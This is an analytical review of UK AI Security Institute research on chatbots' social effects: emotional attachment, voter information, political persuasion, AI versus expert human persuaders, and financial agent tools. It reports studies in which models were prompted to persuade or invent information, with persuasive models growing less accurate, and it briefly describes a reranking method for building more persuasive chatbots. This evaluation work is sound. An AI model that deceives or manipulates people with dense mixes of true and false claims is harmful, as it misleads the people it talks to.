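In 2024 AISI asked whether a model gave rich and poor teenagers different career advice, and in 2025 it planned to ask whether advice was good for the person receiving it. A model could do well on the second test but badly on the first if it gave every teenager advice that improved their wellbeing but suggested the best-paid careers only to richer ones. An average across all users would hide this difference, but AISI could check for it by comparing results between groups. It planned such a comparison for the deception game, to find out whether some people were easier to deceive, but did not mention one for advice.

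### Human-like chatbots and emotional attachment

In September 2024, AISI published a survey of more than a thousand people on whether they wanted AI to be more human-like. Most UK respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

In December 2025 UK AISI reported a survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the UK census, about their use of AI. A third had used it for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The opinion survey could not show this behaviour, but its results are compatible with these, since most people could dislike emotional chatbots while a minority relies on them.

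To study attachment more directly, UK AISI looked at how people reacted to outages of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI characters. It followed a Reddit community of about 2.5 million users devoted to the service. During one outage in June 2025, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, and many were negative. Many users who posted during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness, which UK AISI compared to withdrawal.

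The failure works as a natural experiment because users did not choose when to lose access. But the usual rate was about 33 posts an hour, so even a 30-fold increase comes to roughly 1,000 posts an hour, or one for every 2,500 members. Unaffected users had no reason to post, so the study shows that some users were distressed, but not what share of them.

The public wants AI systems to disclose what they are, and in June 2026 AISI released RealityTest to check whether they do so when users ask. The test covers five languages, in both text and speech.

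### Chatbots and voters

Chatbots could also affect what people know. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 UK general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of everyone surveyed, had used a chatbot to look into current affairs or political issues.

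The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, published in September 2025, described these people as seeking information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". The category in the survey results was broader, covering current affairs in general. Among respondents, 9% listed chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television.

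The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,147 people. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated all the statements again. The researchers used the other two topics to measure how much people's ratings changed without research.

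Chatbot users and search engine users both became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. Doing research improved people's ability to tell the two apart by 0.26 on the study's scale. Using a chatbot rather than a search engine added 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than search engine users.

Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots and search were equally effective goes further than their data. They had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.05 in either direction was negligible, but their interval for the difference is wider than that range, so the result fails the equivalence test that Dubois and colleagues proposed for automated graders. Chatbots could plausibly have been worse than search by about a third of the total benefit of research, or better by half of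 that benefit. The experiment is much stronger evidence for the more important finding, that chatbots did not leave people misinformed overall.

In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed people's beliefs compared with ordinary GPT-4o.

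The researchers also measured trust in institutions, experts, the media and technology, and again found no clear difference between chatbots and search. AISI published this result four months after leaving trust in institutions out of its agenda. The researchers tested for extremism too, but defined it as moving from one side of an issue to the other, so they would not have counted someone who went from mild to fierce support for the same policy.

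The AI Security Institute said that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but acknowledged that it had studied one country, one election and a few models in short sessions. The participants also had a research task to complete, whereas a voter who asks a chatbot to confirm a rumour may come away less well informed.

### What makes a model persuasive

People in the voter study mostly used chatbots to look things up, whereas AISI's persuasion experiments gave the model a position to argue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. It appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December.

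Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers covered 707 issues and assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. They measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

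The preprint compares several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more training compute | 3.2 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different further training | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
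| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

AI persuaded people much more effectively by supplying more facts than by using personal information. The small effect of personal information was surprising because many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each voter.

For the fourth method, the researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the trained model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political group or a fraudster could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a leading company's model, and the company's safeguards would not apply.

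UK AISI's Trends Report overstated one finding. It said that persuasiveness increased with size both in open models that the researchers had trained in the same way and in companies' own models. The preprint found a reliable increase only in the open models. For companies' models, the estimated increase was 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The effect of size is hard to isolate in these models because they were all trained differently.

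More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to focus on facts and evidence.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. A company's safeguards could therefore make a persuasive model more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

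These results are compatible with the voter study, in which a persuasive prompt made no difference, because the two studies measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people could tell true statements from false ones, and compared the persuasive chatbot with an ordinary one. Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether people agreed with a policy, and compared persuasion with no persuasion. A person can change their mind about immigration policy, for example, without believing anything false about immigration.

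The participants were also paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot, so the experiments provide only limited evidence about elections.

### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments did not show whether a model was more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint released in June 2026 and later revised. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best performers in every human group except the random one.

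| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average change in attitude (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | Issues provided a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

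The AI models changed attitudes by about 13 points. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. During coaching, they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that the models won by saying more rather than by arguing better. The advantage would still hold in a real campaign, which would have no reason to slow its chatbot down.

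Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relationship with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. In AISI's earlier tests of deception and misuse, a human victim was usually one possible check on the attack. These results suggest that this check is weak when false information is mixed with a large amount of true information.

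The rules may have favoured the AI, because people could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply. The experiment also took place entirely in writing, between strangers. Fundraisers might do better in person, and a friend or doctor might be more persuasive than either a fundraiser or the AI.

In the final experiment, 18 fundraisers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the AI raised donations by about 21p per person and the fundraisers by about 7p. The result shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than changing a vote.

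The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 they reached from the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A single conversation long before an election would therefore probably matter little, but one in the final week could matter more. Nobody has yet tested the effect of repeated conversations.

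AISI does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly to protect privacy and partly because records of how far each conversation changed someone's mind could be used to train persuasive models, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025. The restriction also makes the research harder for outsiders to check.

### Societal resilience and the systemic safety grants

The persuasion studies measure the effect of one conversation on one person, but some harms appear only when many people or organisations rely on AI at once. For example, a bad trade by one bank's AI agent loses that bank money, but hundreds of agents reacting to the same signal could destabilise a market.

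AISI funded others to study such risks before it announced its own research programme. Its systemic safety grants opened in October 2024 and offered up to £200,000 each to researchers in universities, industry and civil society, so the 20 grants could have cost up to £4 million.

For its own programme, AISI planned to follow the adoption of AI through data, interviews, case studies and observation in workplaces. Besides the labour market and unreliable outputs, it listed four risks to track:

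- widespread overreliance on AI
- instability caused by AI agents interacting in markets or communications
- the use of AI in the core systems of critical national infrastructure
- the mass spread of AI-generated content.

This is monitoring more than evaluation, since there is no single model to test and score. It partly addresses the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection that safety depends on where and how people use a model. AISI said it would concentrate on sectors that greatly affect people's lives, especially where people cannot control or consent to the use of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted AISI to test particular products alongside regulators, but AISI planned to give policymakers evidence about risks across society.

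The first detailed results concerned finance. UK AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy, from lower levels where an agent might only read and analyse data to the top two, where it could carry out actions such as transferring assets. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools fell into the top two levels, with the sharpest rise in the last month.

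The study shows which tools developers were offering but doesn't measure how much money agents were moving. One popular tool could matter more than hundreds that nobody uses. UK AISI did not check whether the tools worked as advertised. The study also excluded private systems inside banks, which may handle much larger sums.

AISI extended this approach in 2026 with an analysis of 177,000 agent tools. It also worked with the government's Future of Work Unit on a pilot study of workers' productivity, and in May it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. By late October 2026, AISI had listed no study on its blog devoted to overreliance, market instability or the mass spread of AI-generated content.
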